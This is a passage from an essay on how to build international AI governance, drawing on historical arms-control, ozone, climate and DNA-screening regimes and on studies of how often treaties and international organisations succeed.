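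A programme combines the marginal and ideal-institution approaches if some idea of the final arrangement affects its first steps. A blueprint can guide first steps because someone who has designed an inspectorate knows which inspection methods to test now and which legal powers to ask for first. Viatopia could guide them too, once MacAskill or others describe its institutions in more detail. Managing a regime complex requires no idea of a final arrangement. Open global investment might be a lasting arrangement or a stage on the way to something else.

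Winter and Bullock deliberately postpone the choice. This is reasonable if better evidence is coming and the options remain available, but companies may become harder to regulate as they grow. Suppose reformers must choose between two large designs, only one of which would work. If they choose now, they have a 50 percent chance of being right. Better evidence would raise this to 90 percent, but each year of waiting brings a 10 percent chance that both designs become politically impossible. After five years, the chance of success is 0.9<sup>5</sup> × 0.9, or 53 percent, which is still slightly better than choosing now, but after six years it is 48 percent. If the annual chance of losing both options were 20 percent, waiting two years would still be better than choosing now, but waiting three would not.

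Conditional rules could limit the delay. A legislature could now pass a strict licensing law that would take effect only if independent evaluators found that AI could do most AI research without human help. Companies would know the rule in advance, and nobody would have to negotiate it during a crisis. However, legislators would have to decide what the licence should require before they had the evidence they were waiting for.

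## What past attempts at global control show

In 1946, governments had to decide how to control atomic energy before anyone knew how soon other countries could build a bomb. The United States proposed a world authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The plan failed, and nuclear inspection expanded in much smaller steps over the next fifty years. Governments and companies have since tried other ways of controlling ozone-destroying chemicals, greenhouse gases and synthetic DNA, with very different results.

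### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study how the world could control atomic energy. The committee sought help from a group of consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. They finished their plan in March.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) concluded that inspection alone would not work. If states ran their own uranium mines and reactors and merely promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to tell a lawful operation from an identical one with a secret military purpose. The report argued that it is much easier to notice an operation that should not exist at all.

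They therefore wanted an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, to do all the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, dig the ore and run the refineries. It would also build and operate the plants that make bomb material, and study atomic explosives so that no state discovered a new danger first. Any other such mine or plant would be illegal, whatever its owner intended. States and companies could still run small research reactors under licence. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no state could seize most of them if the arrangement collapsed.

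This was an unusually pure example of the ideal-institution approach, since the consultants worked out what control required and designed a new body to provide it. The plan also contained the kind of error that critics of blueprints expect. The Authority would have supplied national power plants with "denatured" uranium and plutonium, which the consultants thought nobody could use in a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that denaturing of this kind is not technically possible. An Authority that followed the plan might have sent dangerous material to dozens of countries before anyone corrected the mistake.

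### Baruch's changes and the veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and changed it. He announced his version on 14 June 1946, and five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a rival plan.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
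|---|---|---|---|
| **Uranium mines** | The Authority owns or leases them and does the mining | The Authority controls supplies, but private firms could do the mining | States keep them |
| **American bombs** | The United States hands them over at the end of a series of stages | The United States gives them up once controls are working | Their owner destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
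| **Punishment** | Largely left open | Swift penalties that no state can veto | Each state punishes offenders under its own laws, and the Security Council veto still applies |

Baruch's most controversial change was to rule out the Security Council veto, which the Soviet Union could have used to block any penalty against itself. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said in his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Delegates applauded, but *Time* reported that many privately called the clause "unrealistic".

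Some American critics thought that removing the veto was also pointless. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, argued that if a great power started building bombs, the other states could threaten it or go to war without a vote in the Council. But Baruch had told the public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to drop the demand.

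The order of the steps mattered more. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of the world's uranium, while the United States would have kept its bombs until much later. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

Suppose revealing its mines and laboratories would reduce the Soviet Union's security by 3 units, and the United States later giving up its bombs would increase it by 10. The Soviet Union should agree to go first only if it thinks the chance of American disarmament is above 30 percent. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have taken the risk of going first. If destroying its bombs would reduce its security by 8 units, and Soviet restraint would increase it by 10, it should agree only if it thinks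 the chance of that restraint is above 80 percent.

Negotiators can reduce this problem by dividing a deal into small exchanges. If each side gave up a tenth of what it had at each step, a broken promise would do a tenth as much harm. But some concessions are hard to divide or take back, such as revealing the location of a secret plant, which a rival could then bomb.

At the end of December 1946, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains. Token debate continued into 1948, but the plan was dead by early 1947, according to a US government history by OSTI.

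### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that the plan faced more obstacles than were needed to stop it. One obstacle was a conflict between openness and security. The American military wanted enough access to be sure that no secret bomb programme existed, but Soviet leaders feared that such access would help an enemy plan an attack and might weaken their hold on the country. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any form of monitoring that would have satisfied both sides.

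Stalin also wanted a bomb and had begun a crash programme to build one in August 1945. Cables from his archive show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely. In November 1946, after American delegates criticised the Soviet position for leaving out international control, Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies. According to the Wilson Center's account, this should not be taken as a sign that he wanted an agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin expected Truman to keep his.

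Support in Washington was weak too. Many officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and most expected to keep their monopoly for years. The consultants had warned that the monopoly would end with or without an agreement (Atomic Archive reproduces the passage). But General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American planners.

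Better forecasts might have made the officials keener on a deal, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed policy would have been enough. They think success would have required a very different world, such as one where Stalin had died in 1945 and more accommodating leaders had replaced him, or one where the two countries had been equally strong.

This should discourage reformers who expect fear to produce agreement, because in 1946 people had seen two cities destroyed and their governments still would not take the risk. The episode is much weaker evidence about whether the Authority was a good design, because Stalin opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil and would probably have rejected a modest inspectorate as well.

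The consultants did get the only country with the bomb to officially offer to give it up to a world body, a step that reformers usually consider impossible. Zaidi and Dafoe credit the offer to fear of the weapon, the memory of the war and well-organised scientists. They also caution that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the result. They advise readers to learn from how people formed their beliefs and plans as well as from the outcome.

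### Nuclear inspection in small steps

Inspection began again in the 1950s, without a global plan. Countries that exported reactors and uranium made buyers promise to use them peacefully, and some sent their own inspectors to check. President Eisenhower proposed an international agency in 1953, and the IAEA opened four years later. Exporters then gradually handed their inspections over to it (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020, *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*).

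The International Atomic Energy Agency first applied safeguards in 1959, to a single research reactor in Japan that used Canadian uranium. Its first general rules, in 1961, covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts. In 1962 inspectors began regular work in Japan, Finland, the Congo and at four reactors that the United States had volunteered. Carlson and colleagues note that the board had asked for a review of the rules after two years, so the agency expected to learn from these cases.

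The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, went much further. It extended safeguards to all nuclear material in member states without nuclear weapons, including material they produced themselves. But in practice inspectors concentrated on the material and sites that governments declared.

Iraq exploited this. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme they had missed for years, even though some of the work took place in buildings next to ones they had been visiting. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* attributes the failure mainly to the limits of the safeguards system and only partly to how the agency applied it. The consultants of 1946 had warned about a system in which inspectors merely checked dangerous plants run by states, but an Authority with its own mines might also have missed a hidden plant.

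The agency spent about five years working out a response, according to *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*. One important change was to judge a country's nuclear programme as a whole instead of checking each site separately. Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* recounts that other changes needed new legal rights, which went into a model agreement the board approved in May 1997. States that accept this Additional Protocol give the agency more information and let inspectors visit more places.

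Adoption has been steady but slow. According to the IAEA, its board had approved protocols for 46 states by December 1999, and 144 states had one in force by June 2025. The extra access lets the agency establish more. Of the 137 states with both a protocol and full safeguards that it covered for 2024, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

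President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may not fully explain the low number, because states that do not want nuclear weapons have little reason to stay out of it. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in a 2016 study and still found that membership made states less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

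This history is good evidence for small steps, but it also shows how much they can depend on shocks and an occasional large step. The Non-Proliferation Treaty changed what the agency was for, and inspectors found the flaw in their methods only because Iraq lost a war. In the forty years between the agency's founding and the Additional Protocol, France, China, Israel, India and Pakistan all acquired nuclear weapons or the ability to build them.

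The system could also weaken again. Iran has not let inspectors return to the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025, and on 19 November 2026 four Western governments accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). In May 2026, the treaty's members ended a four-week review without agreement, the third such failure in a row (Lederer, 2026, *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*), even though the chair had tried four drafts (United Nations, 2026, *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*).

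### The Montreal Protocol

The treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals also began modestly and grew much faster. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments committed to research and cooperation but set no limits on production. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. In September 1987, before scientists had proved that CFCs were causing this thinning, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

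Halving CFC use would only have slowed the damage. As the evidence improved and manufacturers developed substitutes, governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. The world has since phased out about 98 percent of ozone-depleting chemicals compared with 1990 levels. UN scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 state by about 2066.

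Several rules made this growth possible. Panels of scientists and engineers report at least every four years, and members can then tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. A large enough majority can bind every member to the change without ratification by national parliaments. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out expensive. From 1990, rich countries paid for poorer ones to switch, and poorer countries had ten extra years to do it.

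Measurements from outside the Montreal Protocol's reporting system have helped enforce the treaty. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal factories, and emissions fell again.

The first step required little of members but gave them an ambitious way to go further. A marginal reformer can cite the halving of CFCs as a modest start, and an institutional designer can cite the voting rule, but neither would have been enough alone.

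### Kyoto and Paris

Climate negotiators copied much of this sequence. They agreed on a general convention in 1992 and added the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. The protocol bound rich countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 percent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012, but set no binding limits for poorer countries. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Canada withdrew.

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the two protocols using economists' estimates, in billions of dollars, of what each was worth to the United States.

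| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Montreal, if every member complied** | 3,575 | 21 |
| **Cutting CFCs alone** | 1,363 | 21 |
| **Kyoto** | 12 | 325 |

These numbers depend heavily on how economists value lives and future harm, and later research would raise the figure for climate. But the gap is so large that it probably explains much of the difference. The United States did not need inspectors or penalties to limit CFCs because its own benefit exceeded the cost, as with a state in the earlier example that gains more from a safeguard than it spends. With greenhouse gases, it expected to pay much more than it would gain.

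Kyoto's results also show why compliance can be a poor measure of success. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took part fully in the first period met their targets, though nine had to buy credits from elsewhere. Much of the reduction came from the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc before anyone signed the protocol. Worldwide, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 50% higher in 2012 than in 1990. Members agreed a second round of targets, which became legally binding on 31 December 2020, the day the period for meeting them ended.

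The Paris Agreement of 2015 had weaker requirements but covered more countries. Each country chooses its own target, reports on its progress, and is supposed to offer a stronger target every five years. Countries face no penalty for missing their targets. Nearly every state joined, although the United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the UN Environment Programme projected warming of 3 to 3.5°C this century. In 2025 it projected 2.8°C under current policies, still far above the agreement's goal of staying well below 2°C. Solar panels and batteries became far cheaper over that time, partly because governments subsidized them, and some of those governments were trying to meet their Paris targets. Nobody can therefore say how much of the improvement is due to the agreement.

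AI companies' safety promises resemble the Paris Agreement more than the Montreal Protocol, since each company writes its own plan and no international body can punish it for falling short. The climate record suggests that such promises are easy to obtain and may slowly become stronger, but are unlikely to be enough if the danger comes quickly.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies began to screen DNA orders without a treaty. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist bought a 78-letter piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. The piece was harmless by itself, but the supplier had not checked what it was. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to check customers and the sequences they ordered. The US government issued voluntary guidance the following year, but it covered only sequences of at least 200 letters, so it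 would not have applied to the journalist's order.

The consortium covers roughly 80 percent of the market, which is impressive for a voluntary rule, but a malicious customer can try several suppliers. If each supplier has an independent 80 percent chance of refusing a dangerous order, the chance that five suppliers all refuse is only 33 percent. Sharing reports of refused orders would help, because the first supplier to refuse could warn the others.

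Suppliers that say they screen may also do it badly. In a 2024 test that the FBI knew about, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 38 companies for disguised fragments of the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic, and 36 sent them. Customers can also split an order into pieces too short to trigger a check, or buy a desktop machine and make the DNA themselves. In 2018 Canadian researchers described how they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA bought by mail for about $100,000.

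The voluntary system can, however, act quickly, which treaties usually cannot. In an effort that took less than a year, researchers at Microsoft found a weakness in the software that screens for toxins and quietly worked with its makers to fix it. The researchers had used AI to redesign known toxins so that they would probably still work but no longer resembled the originals, and the software missed many of them. In a paper in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported that the updated tools caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work.

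Governments have been slower to make screening compulsory. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy. A company that screens has to pay staff to do it and loses some customers to competitors that don't screen. After more than fifteen years, the industry's rules cover most of the market, but a careful attacker would use the part they don't cover.

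### Counting treaties and organisations

A few famous cases can mislead, so some researchers have studied many treaties together. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the broadest review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They collected 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, but those on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly did not.

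Hoffman and colleagues also compared treaty features that negotiators can choose, such as reporting duties, complaint procedures and bodies that oversee compliance. Only enforcement mechanisms appeared to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. This finding fits the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries that had not joined, and it weakens the case for starting reform with reporting alone.

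The review covers only treaties that researchers had studied, a tiny share of the more than 250,000 in existence. Few of the underlying studies could randomly assign similar states to different groups, as a medical trial does with patients. States may also accept enforcement mainly when they already intend to comply, which would make penalties look more useful than they are.

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, a political scientist at Cambridge, found that of the 561 intergovernmental organisations states founded between 1815 and 2006, 216, or about 39 percent, no longer existed. In a later study of why they ended, she found that wars, economic crises and other outside shocks were a leading immediate cause, and that new organisations and those with few members were most at risk. A new AI agency with nine members would belong to both of these groups.

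An organisation can also survive without doing much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray examined international economic organisations, many of them regional trade groups, for signs that they were still working towards their goals. About 52 percent were alive in this sense, 10 percent were dead, and 38 percent were what she calls zombies, which still held meetings and employed staff but made little progress. Organisations did better when their staff had some freedom to act and when their headquarters was in a city where capable people wanted to live.

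Gray's sample did not include weapons inspectors or scientific panels, so a new AI body might not face the same odds. The end of an organisation is also not always a failure. The League of Nations closed in 1946, but the United Nations took over much of its work. Still, these studies weaken the common argument for repair that an existing body at least works, because some of the bodies a reformer might build on could already be zombies.

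### Why the record is hard to read

Governments tend to propose ambitious designs for problems that nothing else has solved, which makes those designs look worse than they are. Suppose that ambitious designs work better than modest ones on every kind of problem, but governments try them mainly on hard problems. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | All problems |
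|---|---|---|---|
| **Ambitious designs** | 6 of 10 succeed | 18 of 90 succeed | 24 of 100 succeed |
| **Modest designs** | 45 of 90 succeed | 1 of 10 succeeds | 46 of 100 succeed |

Ambitious designs succeed more often than modest ones on both easy problems (60 percent against 50) and hard ones (20 percent against 10), even though the last column shows modest designs succeeding almost twice as often overall. A fair comparison has to match cases by difficulty, but researchers often judge how hard a problem was by whether anyone solved it.

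There are also very few ambitious attempts to learn from. If such plans succeeded one time in ten, three attempts would all fail 73 percent of the time. The Baruch Plan's failure is therefore roughly what we should expect, even if similar plans are sometimes worth trying.

Historians can study a plan that was proposed and failed, but not a better institution that nobody thought of, so the historical record is biased toward the marginal approach. When governments banned biological weapons in 1972, they left out inspections because they could not agree on them, and the treaty was still recorded as an achievement. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Nobody can say whether a stronger proposal would have succeeded, since negotiators never seriously tested one. Small reforms can also go unrecorded, because officials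 abandon many of them in committee and historians don't write about them.

A plan can fail and still affect what governments do later. In 1972 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee published *The Baruch Plan*, a history of the 1946 negotiations, because it hoped American diplomats would learn from them before the next round of arms talks with the Soviet Union. Eisenhower had kept a small part of the old idea in 1953, when he proposed that states deposit some of their uranium with a new agency, which became the IAEA. In 2019 the IAEA finally opened a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, so that countries whose supplies were cut off would have less reason to enrich uranium themselves.

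The influence may also have been harmful. Soviet officials left the 1946 talks convinced that the United States would dominate any international authority, and they may have trusted the next American proposal less as a result. To decide whether the Baruch Plan was worth attempting, a historian would have to compare the next fifty years with what would have happened if the United States had never proposed it.
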